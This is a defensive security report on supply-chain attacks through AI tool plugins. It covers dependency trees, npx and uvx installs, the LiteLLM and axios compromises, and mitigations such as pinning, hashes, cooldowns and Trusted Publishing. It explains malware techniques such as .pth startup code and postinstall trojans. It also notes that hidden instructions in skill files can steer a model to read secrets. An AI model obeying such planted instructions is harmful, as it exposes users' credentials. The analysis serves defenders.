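# Dependency chains in AI tool plugins: secondary packages, subprocesses and environment variables as attack surface

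## What an AI tool plugin installs, starts and can read

An AI tool plugin is an add-on that gives an AI application new tools or instructions. Programmers use plugins to connect a coding assistant to a database, to teach it how their company releases software, or to run a check after each edit. A plugin is often only a few files, but it also installs other people's code as packages from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). The plugin's author chose some of these packages, and the rest are installed because other packages depend on them. Most of this code runs on the user's computer, with the user's access to files and passwords.

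Attacks on package registries are much older than AI plugins. Criminals have taken over maintainers' accounts, published malware under names that resemble popular ones, and hidden it in small packages that larger packages pull in. Plugins use the same registries, so they face the same attacks. In March 2026, for example, malware in the Python package LiteLLM arrived through a plugin's dependency. The difference with plugins is that an AI application starts their programs automatically, often at every session, on a machine that tends to hold API keys, cloud credentials and source code.

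In this report, "plugin" covers MCP servers, skills, hooks, editor extensions and bundles that combine several parts. The client is the AI application that starts or connects to the plugin, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or the code editor Cursor. An MCP server is a program, running on the user's machine or remotely, that offers tools to the client through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for such connections. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent (an AI model that acts through tools) loads for a particular kind of task. A hook is a command that the client runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session.

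### What a bundle contains

Each client used to have its own packaging for bundles, so an author who wanted to reach several clients had to maintain several versions of the same bundle. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced a common format, which GitHub published on August 6 with AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel. Google joined as a core maintainer the same day.

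Under the Agent Plugins specification, a plugin is a directory. The manifest, `plugin.json`, sits at the top and contains the plugin's name and other metadata. Skills go in a `skills` folder, and `mcp.json` lists the MCP servers. Version 1.0 has no other component types. It leaves out hooks because clients still handle them too differently. A plugin author can still ship hooks in the same directory, in a folder named after the client they are for, so one client will run hooks that another ignores.

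The manifest format defines ten fields, including version, author, repository and licence. None is for file hashes, a signature or the packages that the plugin will install. Adding a top-level field for these doesn't help, because clients must report unknown fields and then ignore them, although a client can define its own data in a reserved section. A user can therefore read the whole manifest without learning what the plugin depends on.

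The specification requires a client to refuse any path in the package that leads outside the plugin's directory, including through a symbolic link. This stops a plugin from presenting a file elsewhere on the disk as its own. But the rules "do not sandbox a plugin subprocess", so once a program from the plugin is running, it can open whatever the operating system allows.

Anthropic's own format for Claude Code is wider. In July 2026 Anthropic's plugin reference also listed specialised agents, language servers (programs that give an editor or agent information about code) and monitors, which are shell commands that run in the background for a whole session. A plugin can also add executables that Claude can call by name. In August the software company Red Hat published a security guide for authors of Claude Code plugins, which sets out how an attacker could use each of the main components:

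| Component | When it acts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SessionStart hook | At every session, before the user does anything | Can read cloud credentials from the environment, install packages, send data out or make itself permanent |
| Script | When another component calls it | Runs with the user's full permissions and no model involved; a backdoor can look like a routine logging change |
| Command | When the user invokes it | Triggers tool calls, file reads and scripts |
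| MCP server configuration | When the client registers the server | The operator of a remote server can change what it returns with no commit for anyone to review |
| Skill text (`SKILL.md`) | When the client loads it into the model's context | Hidden instructions can direct the model to read sensitive files or make network requests |

Red Hat considers the last row the most dangerous because code scanners can't check English prose. The other rows involve ordinary programs, so developers' existing defences apply to them, at least in principle.

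### From a configuration entry to a running process

Anthropic's July reference includes a sample entry for a local MCP server. The entry's command, `npx` with the package name `@company/mcp-server` and one option as arguments, is enough to download and run a program.

When the user enables a plugin, Claude Code automatically starts the plugin's MCP servers. The client reads the server's entry and looks up the command. The Agent Plugins specification requires the command to be a single executable, either a bare name that the operating system can find, such as `npx`, or a path inside the plugin. The package that `npx` will fetch appears only in the arguments, which the specification treats as opaque strings that its path rules do not cover. The client therefore checks the command name `npx` but not the package it downloads.

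The client also assembles the environment variables, which are named values that a process receives when it starts. Developers use them for settings and very often for secrets such as API keys. The specification lets the client pass on everything in its own environment, leave variables out or clean them up. The client then adds the values from the plugin's configuration, and finally two variables with the locations of the plugin's files and its data folder. Two clients that follow the specification can therefore give the same server access to quite different secrets.

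`npx` is a package runner, a tool that downloads a package with its dependencies and runs it in one step (`uvx` does the same for Python). If `npx` has no usable copy in its cache, it contacts the npm registry. The sample entry gives no version, so a new machine normally gets the release the publisher currently marks as the latest. The resolver, a part of the installer, then picks a version of each direct and indirect dependency within the allowed ranges. `npx` downloads the packages and starts the server as a subprocess, which is a program started by another program. A subprocess normally inherits its parent's permissions and environment variables, so any programs the server starts normally inherit them too.

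The server loads its start-up packages before it completes the protocol's opening exchange, and the client can request a list of tools only after that exchange. A client may ask the user to approve each tool call, but these prompts come too late to stop any package loaded at start-up from running.

Base, a blockchain network with its own plugin format, describes a local MCP server in its documentation as "arbitrary code execution on the user's machine". It requires such servers to carry a risk label and their arguments to pin a version rather than use the latest one. A remote server avoids running code locally, but the user has to rely on code they cannot inspect.

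### One approval, seven packages

Suppose a plugin starts a server called notes-server, which lets an agent search the user's notes. The names below are invented. Each line gives the versions that the package above it accepts, then the version the resolver picked.

```
notes-server                          1.4.0
├── wire-kit          ^2.0        →   2.3.1
│   ├── page-fetcher  ^1.6        →   1.9.0
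│   │   └── hop-rules ^3.1        →   3.1.4
│   └── shape-check   ^4.0        →   4.2.0
└── date-reader       2.2.0       →   2.2.0
    └── zone-table    >=1.0       →   5.0.2
```

The user approved notes-server. Its direct dependencies are the two packages its author named, wire-kit and date-reader. The other four are transitive dependencies, which are installed because another dependency needs them. The seven packages may have seven different maintainers, and anyone who steals one maintainer's publishing credentials can release a new version of that maintainer's package.

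All seven run in the same process. Node.js and Python do not ordinarily isolate a program's packages from each other, so code in zone-table can read the API key the user gave to notes-server. Storing the key securely does not prevent this. Claude Code can ask the user for a secret when a plugin is enabled and keep it in the system's credential store, but according to the October 2026 text of Anthropic's plugin reference, it then exports the value to the plugin's hook processes as an environment variable. The credential store protects the secret on disk, but the hook and any package it loads can read the secret at run time.

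The entries in the middle of the diagram are version ranges. `^2.0` accepts any release from 2.0 up to but not including 3.0, while `>=1.0` has no upper limit. Ranges are both convenient and risky because new releases, including bug fixes, reach users without anyone further up the tree doing anything.

A version pin names one exact version of a package, but it doesn't pin that package's own dependencies. notes-server pins date-reader to 2.2.0, but date-reader accepts almost any version of zone-table. If an attacker publishes zone-table 5.0.3, fresh installs will include it even though notes-server and date-reader haven't changed. Writing `notes-server@1.4.0` in the plugin's configuration doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the version of notes-server but not the version of zone-table.

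A lock file records the exact version and file hash of every package in the dependency tree. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and an installer that follows the lock file will reject a file whose hash doesn't match. However, npm leaves the ordinary lock file, `package-lock.json`, out of the packages it publishes, so someone who starts a plugin's server through `npx` normally gets a fresh choice of versions, regardless of which combination the author tested. Even when the lock file does reach the user, it pins the malicious release if the author created it during an attack.

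Some installers also offer a cooldown, a setting that blocks releases published within the last few days, in the hope that somebody will notice a malicious one before the wait ends. A cooldown would block zone-table 5.0.3 tomorrow morning, but it would also delay an urgent security fix unless the user makes an exception.

An audit checks packages or source code for known vulnerabilities, known malware or suspicious patterns. It can cover all seven packages, but malware that is an hour old is unlikely to be listed as known yet, and suspicious patterns don't prove that code is malicious.

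Provenance is signed evidence of which repository and build process produced a package. Red Hat distinguishes it from Trusted Publishing, which shows who triggered a release and replaces a stored upload token with a short-lived credential tied to a named build workflow. Both npm and PyPI support provenance through Sigstore, a signing system with a public log. If an attacker steals a token and uploads a package from a laptop, the package will lack the expected provenance, and an installer that requires it can refuse the package. If the attacker instead gets malicious code into the real repository, the official build will sign it like any other release.

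### When code can arrive

When a user installs a plugin, Claude Code copies its files into a local cache and also installs any other plugins it declares as dependencies. These plugins form a second dependency tree above the tree of packages. Anthropic's page on plugin dependencies describes much the same rules that package managers use. Each dependency follows the latest version in its marketplace (a catalogue of plugins) unless the author sets a version range, in which case Claude Code normally takes the highest tagged release that fits. By default, Claude Code will not fetch a missing dependency from a second marketplace, because the user may never have looked at that source. The owner of the first marketplace can lift this restriction by adding the second to a list of allowed sources, and users can get around it by installing the dependency from the second marketplace first.

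Code can also run while a package installer is still working. A package may come with install scripts, which an installer such as npm can execute before anyone has called a single function in the package. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, turns these scripts off when it installs the npm dependencies of a plugin from a git repository. That closes off one moment only. The rest of the package's code still runs when the plugin loads it. (The same OpenClaw command also turns off npm's audit.)

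A plugin can also install software the first time it runs. A harmless example is Anthropic's Security Guidance plugin, which makes Claude review its own code changes for vulnerabilities. The plugin is built from hooks. Anthropic's *Catch security issues as Claude writes code* explains that a hook at the start of the first session creates a Python virtual environment, a separate folder for Python packages, and installs the Claude Agent SDK into it from the network. Anthropic's November 2026 text still describes this step. Anthropic lists the download under the plugin's prerequisites, and if it fails, users who sign in with Anthropic directly get a simpler version of the commit review. But someone who read every file in the plugin before installing it would have seen only the instruction to fetch the SDK, not the SDK itself or the packages it depends on.

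Many other plugins probably work this way. The Agent Plugins specification suggests that authors keep installed dependencies in the plugin's data folder, which survives updates. Anthropic's July reference recommended a hook to install them. At the start of each session, the hook compares the plugin's `package.json`, the file that names its direct dependencies, with a saved copy. If the two differ, or there is no saved copy, it copies the file into the data folder and runs `npm install` there. It copies only that file, so the first install ignores any lock file the author put beside it. The October version of the reference no longer includes this example.

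Each time the tool starts a new session, the plugin's session-start hooks run and its MCP servers launch again. A package runner may also fetch a newer release if its cached copy is missing or no longer fits the request. A plugin can therefore run without problems for months and then load new code, even though its own files haven't changed.

Automatic updates do change those files. According to Anthropic's November 2026 guide to installing plugins, they are on by default for most of its official marketplaces and off for the community marketplace and other third-party ones. When they are on, Claude Code refreshes the plugins after a session starts, and the next session loads the new versions. Having updates off by default for third-party marketplaces slows down an attacker who gets a bad commit into a plugin, but it doesn't affect zone-table, because the setting covers the plugin's files and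 `npx` chooses package versions by its own rules.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the author of a Claude Code plugin can set a version number, and users then stay on that version until the author changes it. Authors can also give version ranges for the plugins they depend on, and a marketplace can use a commit pin, which refers to one exact state of a git repository. Red Hat's guide is therefore too strong, at least for Claude Code, when it describes updates as having "no version pinning, no content hash", so that anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is on the default branch at that moment. Its concern is still valid, though, because an attacker who controls the repository can also raise the version number. And if someone moves a release tag to a different commit, Claude Code fetches the new contents at the next install.

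### What the user agreed to

A user who installs a plugin from inside a Claude Code session first sees a pane with its details. Anthropic's guide says the pane can list the commands, agents, skills, hooks and servers that the plugin will add, and advises users to read it. For a plugin from a local or custom marketplace, the pane may show only a notice that Claude Code will discover the components at installation. Even the full list covers only components, so for the invented plugin above it would show the MCP server but not the seven packages that come with it.

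The list also doesn't show how the components will work together. Suppose the notes plugin also has a skill for writing weekly summaries. When the user asks for a summary, the agent loads the skill, the skill's instructions call for a script, and the script sends a request to a server. Red Hat describes a similar chain and points out that the user consented only to the install, not to the individual steps. Pluto Security, which sells security products, similarly criticizes a single "opaque click of consent" that activates skills, servers, hooks and programs together. Some of the later steps may still trigger a permission prompt, depending on the client and its settings. A hook at the start of a session runs before the user has typed anything.

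A project can list its MCP servers in a file called `.mcp.json`, where the team can review each change. Anthropic's security documentation warns that this file does not show every server a session can load, since plugins can add their own.

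## The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026: malware through a plugin's dependency

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use AI models from many providers through one interface. Developers and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* on the attack. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI. Six minutes after the second upload, the code editor Cursor fetched that version onto the laptop of Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, because an MCP server on the laptop depended on LiteLLM. McMahon reported the malware to PyPI and published his logs, so the route from PyPI to the plugin is unusually well documented.

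### A security scanner that could read the publishing token

The attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically whenever they build a release. According to Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, in late February and stole a privileged access token. Aqua disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets during the changeover.

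On March 19 they used their remaining access to publish a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. They also moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, which runs the scanner inside GitHub Actions. A tag is a readable label for a commit, and anyone with enough access to the repository can point it at a different one. Projects that requested an old version by its tag therefore received new code, which pinning to a commit would have prevented. In trivy-action the malware ran before the real scan, so the job's output looked normal.

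LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy too. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three weaknesses in that pipeline. All its steps shared one environment on the build service CircleCI, that environment held the PyPI publishing credentials as long-lived environment variables, and the pipeline did not pin Trivy's version. Because the environment was shared, Trivy could read the publishing credentials, which a scanner does not need.

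Other accounts disagree on the details. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the pipeline installed Trivy through apt, a Linux package installer, without specifying a version, but also that the token was stolen from a GitHub Actions machine. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) gives a movable reference to the Trivy GitHub Action as the cause. LiteLLM's account of its own pipeline is probably the most reliable. Snyk also dates the scan to March 24, but Aqua had withdrawn version 0.69.4 on the evening of March 19, so the attackers probably held the token for several days before using it.

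### Six minutes from PyPI to Cursor

The first malicious version, 1.82.7, appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 followed at 10:52. The attackers uploaded both directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's GitHub repository had no tag for either version, but installers don't check for one.

Cursor had already tried and failed that morning to start futuresearch-mcp-legacy, an old MCP server that FutureSearch had mostly retired. The log in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) shows Cursor trying again at 10:58:37 through the package runner uvx. The server's requirements did not pin LiteLLM, so the resolver picked the newest release, 1.82.8. uvx installed 77 packages and started the server without McMahon typing a command or agreeing to an update.

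The laptop also held a FutureSearch project that had a safe version of LiteLLM installed, 1.70.4, and accepted only versions below 1.77.3. That limit did not apply to the MCP server, because uvx gives each tool a separate environment and chooses package versions from that tool's own requirements.

FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* attributes the infection to an ordinary unpinned dependency, with no prompt injection (hidden instructions that mislead a model). PyPI says the malware differed from most on its registry because it came inside a package people already used, rather than in a new one they had to be persuaded to install.

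### Why the malware needed no import

A Python package normally does nothing until a program imports it, and this was true of version 1.82.7. The attackers had put their code in `proxy_server.py`, part of LiteLLM's gateway, which passes requests from many applications to model providers. The code ran only when something imported the gateway, so a program that used LiteLLM just to call a model would not have triggered it.

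LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports the same code in 1.82.8, along with a new file called `litellm_init.pth`. Whenever Python starts, it reads any files ending in `.pth` in the folder that holds installed packages. Most lines in these files specify another folder where Python should look for code, but Python executes any line that begins with the word `import`. Python's *bpo-33944* (2019), a documentation change, warns that such a line runs at every start-up, whether or not the program uses the module concerned. The attackers' line started a second Python process and gave it an encoded program to run.

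That program collected SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, shell history and `.env` files, where developers keep settings and secrets. It also copied every environment variable. It encrypted all of this and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address registered the day before and unconnected to the real project. The malware then tried to install a backdoor that would check for further instructions every five minutes. If it found credentials for a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run software together, it tried to spread to every machine in the cluster.

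The attackers had made a mistake, though. The second process was also Python, in the same environment, so it read the same `.pth` file when it started and launched a third process, which launched a fourth. McMahon's laptop reached about 11,000 processes and froze. When he forced it to shut down at 11:09, the backdoor's file, created two minutes earlier, was still empty.

McMahon then asked Claude Code to find out what had happened. Claude at first concluded that the strange commands were a side effect of how it ran Python, not malware. McMahon doubted this and kept asking. By 11:40 they had found the `.pth` file in uv's cache, and at 11:58 Claude downloaded a fresh copy of the release from PyPI in an isolated container and confirmed that it contained the same file. McMahon emailed PyPI straight away. When he later reopened Cursor, it triggered the malicious package a second time.

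Less conspicuous malware could have gone unnoticed for much longer. After the attack became public, the attackers tried to hide the news. Snyk counted 88 comments from 73 accounts within 102 seconds on the GitHub discussion of the attack, which the attackers then closed using a maintainer's stolen account.

### Whether it ran during installation

FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, a follow-up analysis, is not quite right about how Python works when it states that the `.pth` file ran during `pip install` itself because pip is a Python program. Snyk repeats the claim, and PyPI's incident report also describes the malware as running on install.

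The malicious version 1.82.8 was a wheel, a ready-built archive that pip installs by copying files into place, without running install scripts. Python reads `.pth` files only at startup, so the process running pip would not normally read the newly copied `litellm_init.pth`. The next Python process in the same environment would read it, even if it was only another pip command. *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code*, from the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, similarly explains that the wheel format protects users at install time but not from what runs next.

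The difference was only moments for McMahon, because uvx starts the server as soon as it has installed the packages. It matters more for FutureSearch's statistics, which treat each of the 23,142 pip downloads of 1.82.8 as an environment where the malware ran. Some of those environments may never have started Python again before being deleted, so the figure is better read as an upper limit. Turning off install scripts, as OpenClaw does for some plugins, would not have stopped this attack, because the malware ran when Python started.

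In April 2026, Python's developers accepted PEP 829, a proposal to phase out executable lines in `.pth` files. Packages that need to run code at start-up will instead use separate files ending in `.start`, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 829?* explains. The old lines will still work in most cases through Python 3.17. In the developers' discussion of *PEP 829*, supporters argued that a scanner will be able to spot start-up code from file names alone. Critics replied that a malicious package can hijack Python in other ways, for example by placing a file where Python will load it instead of a well-known library. I think both are right, because the change makes auditing easier but leaves the main risk in place.

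### How 88% of dependent packages allowed a bad version

A resolver normally selects the newest release that fits every requirement. The attackers numbered their releases to directly follow the genuine 1.82.6, which made them the newest and put them within most of the version ranges that other developers had written.

FutureSearch looked up every PyPI package that names LiteLLM as a direct dependency. It found 2,337, of which 2,054 (88%) would have accepted a malicious version:

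| Requirement on LiteLLM | Example | Packages | Share | Allowed a malicious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | `litellm` | 283 | 12% | Yes |
| Lower limit only | `litellm>=1.80` | 1,388 | 59% | Yes |
| Upper limit above 1.82.x | `litellm>=1.0,<2.0` | 383 | 16% | Yes |
| Upper limit below 1.82.x | `litellm>=1.0,<1.82` | 74 | 3% | No |
| Exact pin to a safe version | `litellm==1.80.0` | 209 | 9% | No |

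Developers set an upper limit such as `<2.0`, as in the third row, because they expect version 2.0 to contain changes that break their program. The limit protects them from those changes, but an attacker can publish malware under any unused version number, including one below the limit. The 74 packages with a lower limit were safe mainly because their developers had not yet allowed the 1.82 series.

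The survey counted only direct dependents, so it missed packages that install LiteLLM through another dependency. It also counted every package equally, regardless of how many users it had. Some well-known packages were exposed. Snyk lists DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI, all used to build AI applications, among the projects that proposed or made changes that day to exclude the compromised versions. The coding assistant Aider was safe because it pinned LiteLLM.

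Lock files did not protect users, for much the same reason as on npm. An MCP server developer whose lock file was a week old would have kept building with an older LiteLLM, but someone who ran the published server through `uvx` could still have received the malicious release, because installers normally use the version ranges in a PyPI package's metadata.

Ordinary libraries have a good reason for this arrangement. A Python environment can normally hold only one version of each package, so two libraries that required different exact versions of LiteLLM could not be installed together. An MCP server, however, is a complete application, and uvx gives it its own environment, so its author could publish exact pins without causing version conflicts with other software. The pins would have to cover transitive dependencies too, and the author would have to release a new version of the server for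 each security fix.

### Two counts of the exposure

FutureSearch reported an exposure of 46 minutes, from 10:39 to 11:25, and counted 46,996 downloads of the two malicious versions in PyPI's public download logs. LiteLLM also reported about 40 minutes, but PyPI reported 2 hours and 32 minutes and over 119,000 downloads.

PyPI's figure for the duration is more reliable because PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. FutureSearch's own log supports that figure, since it shows the release still available for download at 11:58, more than half an hour after the supposed quarantine. FutureSearch's count, which covers the shorter period, is still useful because it is broken down by version. Version 1.82.8 accounted for 32,464 of the downloads, and 1.82.7, which did harm only if imported, accounted for the other 14,532. Neither count measures the number of victims, because automated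 builds can download the same package many times a day.

PyPI also estimated that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installs were unpinned, which can be checked against the usual install rate. At 15 to 20 million installs a week, or 1,488 to 1,984 a minute, one would expect roughly 226,000 to 302,000 installs in 152 minutes. The 119,000 malicious downloads are 53% of the lower figure and 39% of the higher one. The estimate assumes that traffic that morning was close to the weekly average, and "unpinned" must include any version range that allowed the newest release.

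This share is much lower than FutureSearch's 88%, but FutureSearch counted packages by the requirements they publish, while PyPI counted installs. Many installs come from applications with their own lock file or pin, which can keep LiteLLM at an older version even when the intermediate packages would accept the latest one.

In August, eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reported that the security company Hudson Rock had found an archive of 433,909 files of stolen data. It included 118,829 sets of data from automated build machines, tied to 2,488 business domains. The same attackers also stole data from build machines through Trivy, so it is hard to know how much of this came through LiteLLM.

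### Which defences would have worked at 10:58

Pinning futuresearch-mcp-legacy to version 0.6.0 in Cursor's configuration would not have helped, because the server would still have installed the malicious version of LiteLLM. Pinning LiteLLM in the server's own requirements would have worked, just as pinned dependencies protected LiteLLM's official Docker image.

A lock file with hashes would also have worked if it had been created before 10:39 and uvx had used it, because the installer would then never have requested 1.82.8. Snyk points out that pip's hash check would have accepted the malicious release, since the file on PyPI was the one the attackers had uploaded with valid credentials.

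A cooldown would have taken McMahon the least effort of all the defences. With a three-day wait, the resolver would have ignored both versions, which were gone within three hours. PyPI recommends setting the wait once for the whole machine, so it covers every pip or uv command. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) records in *22 posts tagged “supply-chain”* that uv had accepted a relative setting such as "three days" since December 2025. At the time of the attack, pip accepted only a fixed date. It added support for relative settings in April.

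A three-day wait also looks long enough for the related attacks. Aqua contained the March 19 release in about three hours. On March 27 the same group published malicious versions of telnyx, a Python package for a phone and messaging service, and PyPI quarantined them after 3 hours and 42 minutes. But somebody has to notice the malware during the wait. McMahon noticed the LiteLLM malware, having no cooldown and a laptop that crashed because of a bug. If every user waited three days, discovery would depend more on the researchers who scan new packages, and malware with less obvious effects could go unnoticed until the wait was over.

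PyPI acknowledges that a cooldown can delay urgent security fixes, and advises developers to use a vulnerability scanner as well. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose dependency updates to software projects, skip the cooldown for security fixes by default, and a user can override it manually for a single install. GitHub has since made a three-day cooldown the default for Dependabot's other updates, according to Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*. These measures suit a plugin less well than a project whose maintainers watch its dependencies, because hardly anyone runs Dependabot on the packages that uvx fetches in the background. To override the cooldown, the plugin's user would have to hear about the fix and know that the plugin needs it.

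A vulnerability audit at 10:58 would have found nothing, because no one had reported the release yet. The OSV entry on Trivy had appeared the evening before, but a check of the MCP server's packages would not have led to it, because Trivy was not one of them and had only run in LiteLLM's build pipeline. GCVE's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026) dates GitHub's advisory on Trivy to 17:53 on March 24, after PyPI had stopped offering the malicious LiteLLM versions. A search for suspicious patterns had a better chance of detecting the malware. A `.pth` file that starts another process and decodes a hidden program is a strong warning sign, but Snyk knew of no widely used pip add-on that checks for one.

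LiteLLM's maintainers had more warning than its users, because Aqua had published guidance for Trivy users on March 20, four days before the upload. If the maintainers had replaced the PyPI token then, the stolen copy would have been useless.

FutureSearch argues that Trusted Publishing would have prevented the attack. It would have made the attack harder, because there would have been no long-lived PyPI token to steal and use later. But LiteLLM could not simply have switched it on, because it was building on CircleCI and PyPI supports Trusted Publishing only from GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState. LiteLLM's maintainers have since moved to adopt it through GitHub Actions. Short-lived credentials also don't help much if a malicious scanner runs in the same job that publishes the package, since the scanner could misuse the credential while it is valid. Dholakia and Jaff therefore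 also plan to run tests, scans and publishing in separate environments.

### What a version number fails to fix

The attackers published new versions, so people who had pinned an exact older version were safe. The attackers could have reached many of those people too by adding a malicious file to an older release. A PyPI release is a set of files, for example one for each operating system or Python version. Nobody can replace an uploaded file, but until July 2026 a maintainer could add another file to a release years after publishing it. A participant in *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* explains that maintainers upload the files one at a time and that PyPI has no step that marks a release as finished.

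Someone with LiteLLM's token could therefore have added a malicious file to version 1.80.0. Installers usually prefer a file built for the user's system over a general one, so a user who had pinned `litellm==1.80.0` might have received the new file. A cooldown that checks each file's upload time would have blocked it, as would a lock file with hashes, but pinning the version number alone would not. The 209 packages that FutureSearch lists as safely pinned were safe partly because the attackers didn't try this.

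PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old. Its staff first discussed the idea in January 2024, but some projects relied on late uploads to support new versions of Python, and the discussion stalled. The LiteLLM and telnyx attacks revived it. PyPI then checked the 15,000 most popular projects and found that only 56 had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. PyPI made the change on July 8.

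PyPI's maintainers know of no attack that used late uploads. They also warn users not to rely on the rule yet, because an installer cannot check whether a release is closed. A release still accepts new files for its first 14 days. Pinning a version without a hash is now safer for older releases, but only a hash identifies the file itself.

### Moving the server off the laptop

FutureSearch has replaced the local MCP server with a remote one. Cursor now connects to FutureSearch's machines, and uvx no longer downloads the server and its dependencies to the user's laptop. If LiteLLM or another dependency is compromised again, the malware will not be able to read the user's SSH keys or freeze the laptop through this plugin. FutureSearch can also choose one version for all users and check it before an update, whereas previously each user's resolver selected a version anew.

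FutureSearch says this "collapses this entire attack surface", which is true of the user's machine but not of the server. The remote program still has dependencies, and a malicious one would run on the same server as FutureSearch's credentials and the data its users send. Users have to rely on FutureSearch to audit those packages and apply cooldowns, and any other local plugins they have will still fetch packages.

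## Hijacked npm packages that reach plugins: axios and MemTensor

Attackers were taking over trusted npm packages long before AI plugins existed. The standard example is event-stream, a small JavaScript library for processing data in steps. In 2018 its author, who no longer used it, gave publishing rights to a volunteer who had offered to help. The volunteer added a dependency called flatmap-stream. A later release of flatmap-stream contained code meant to steal bitcoin from users of Copay, a wallet application that depended on event-stream. The attacker encrypted the code so that it worked only inside Copay, and other programs behaved normally. The malicious code stayed on npm for about seven weeks.

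In July of the same year, an attacker logged in to npm as a maintainer of eslint-scope, a code-analysis library, using a password the maintainer had also used elsewhere. The attacker published a release with an install script that stole other developers' npm publishing tokens.

Most later takeovers have worked in similar ways. The package keeps its name and reputation, and users get the malware through an ordinary install or update. The malicious code is usually in the npm package but not in the main branch of the public repository, so people who read the code on GitHub don't see it. Attackers were still using this method on August 4, 2026, when malware reached the storage library keyv and eight related packages after an attacker compromised the maintainer's GitHub account, according to Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack*.

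A hijacked package can be a dependency several steps away from a plugin, or the plugin itself. In March 2026, attackers hijacked axios, a general web library that many plugin users have never heard of. In September, attackers hijacked an npm package at the software company MemTensor. That package was a plugin that people had installed by name.

### One added line in axios

JavaScript programs use axios to send requests to web services. Trend Micro, a security company, puts its downloads at over 100 million a week, and Datadog Security Labs counts 174,000 npm packages that depend on it. (Datadog gives only 3 million weekly downloads, which is probably a mistake, since Lawrence, in *axios compromised on npm*, also reports about 100 million.)

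The attackers first gained access to the computer of axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. They did this by impersonating someone else, setting up a fake Slack workspace and arranging a Microsoft Teams meeting, according to Saayman's account. Solar Designer (2026) quotes that account in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, a message to a security mailing list.

With control of Saayman's npm account, the attackers could publish axios themselves. The project already used Trusted Publishing, and the genuine version 1.14.0 had come from its GitHub workflow. According to the security company Socket, early discussion among the maintainers suggested that the project had also kept a long-lived npm token. Trusted Publishing protects a package only if the maintainers disable the older ways of uploading it. Socket also reports that another axios collaborator tried to remove the attackers' access but could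 not, because the hijacked account had higher permissions.

Endor Labs compared axios versions 1.14.0 and 1.14.1 and found that the attackers' only change was a new line in `package.json`, which added a dependency called plain-crypto-js. The name resembles that of the popular library crypto-js. None of the 86 files in axios imports the new dependency, and the two archives differ in size by one byte.

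Someone who tested the new axios would therefore have seen it work as before, and a scanner that examined only the axios code would have found nothing. The attack relied on npm running the install scripts of every package it downloads, even packages that no program uses. After installing plain-crypto-js, npm ran its `postinstall` script, which downloaded a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control a computer remotely, for Windows, macOS or Linux.

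Trend Micro traces the preparations back about 18 hours, to 05:57 UTC on March 30, when the attackers published plain-crypto-js 4.2.0 so that the package would not look brand new when axios began to require it. According to Socket, they published version 4.2.1, the one axios would install, at 23:59 that night. Datadog dates the start of the attack to 00:21, 22 minutes later. A check of the package's age would have found that it was most of a day old, but a cooldown would have blocked the new releases of both packages.

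The attackers published two malicious versions of axios, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, within 39 minutes. They needed both because many older programs still use the 0.x series, and a range such as `^0.30.0` does not accept version 1. SafeDep's *axios Compromised* explains that projects with either `^1.14.0` or `^0.30.0` would move to a malicious version at the next fresh install.

npm removed the packages at about 03:25, a little over three hours after the attack began. At 100 million downloads a week, one would expect about 1.8 million downloads of axios in that time. The number of malicious copies must be well below this, because many of those installs came from projects with a lock file or a pin to an older version.

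### Malware that removes its own traces

After running, the trojan deleted its files and replaced the `package.json` of plain-crypto-js with a clean one that had no install script. United Nations University warns that neither `npm audit` nor a manual look at the installed folder will reveal the infection. Anyone who suspects they were affected has to check their build logs for the install, or their network logs for connections to the attackers' server.

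This is harder for a plugin's user than for a software team, because a team that builds its product on a server usually keeps a log of each build. When a client starts an MCP server through `npx`, the record of installed packages may be a few lines in a log the user has never opened, if the client keeps them. McMahon could reconstruct the LiteLLM infection because the malicious file was still in uv's cache.

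The malware installed a backdoor called WAVESHAPER.V2. According to the security company SOCRadar, it can collect system information, list folders, run commands and download more programs. Datadog found bugs in the Windows and Linux versions that made the backdoor less capable in practice than intended. The Linux version crashes inside containers, so an MCP server in a Linux container would have been spared partly by luck.

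Halting Problems' *Axios npm Package Compromise (UNC1069)*, citing Google's threat researchers, names the attacker as UNC1069, a group Google links to North Korea. SOCRadar reports that Saayman found the deception very similar to tactics Google had recently described in a report on the same group. Datadog compared the attack with the Trivy and LiteLLM compromises from days earlier and concluded that the methods did not match. Two unrelated groups therefore seem to have hijacked major packages within about a week of each other.

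### The libraries that MCP servers share

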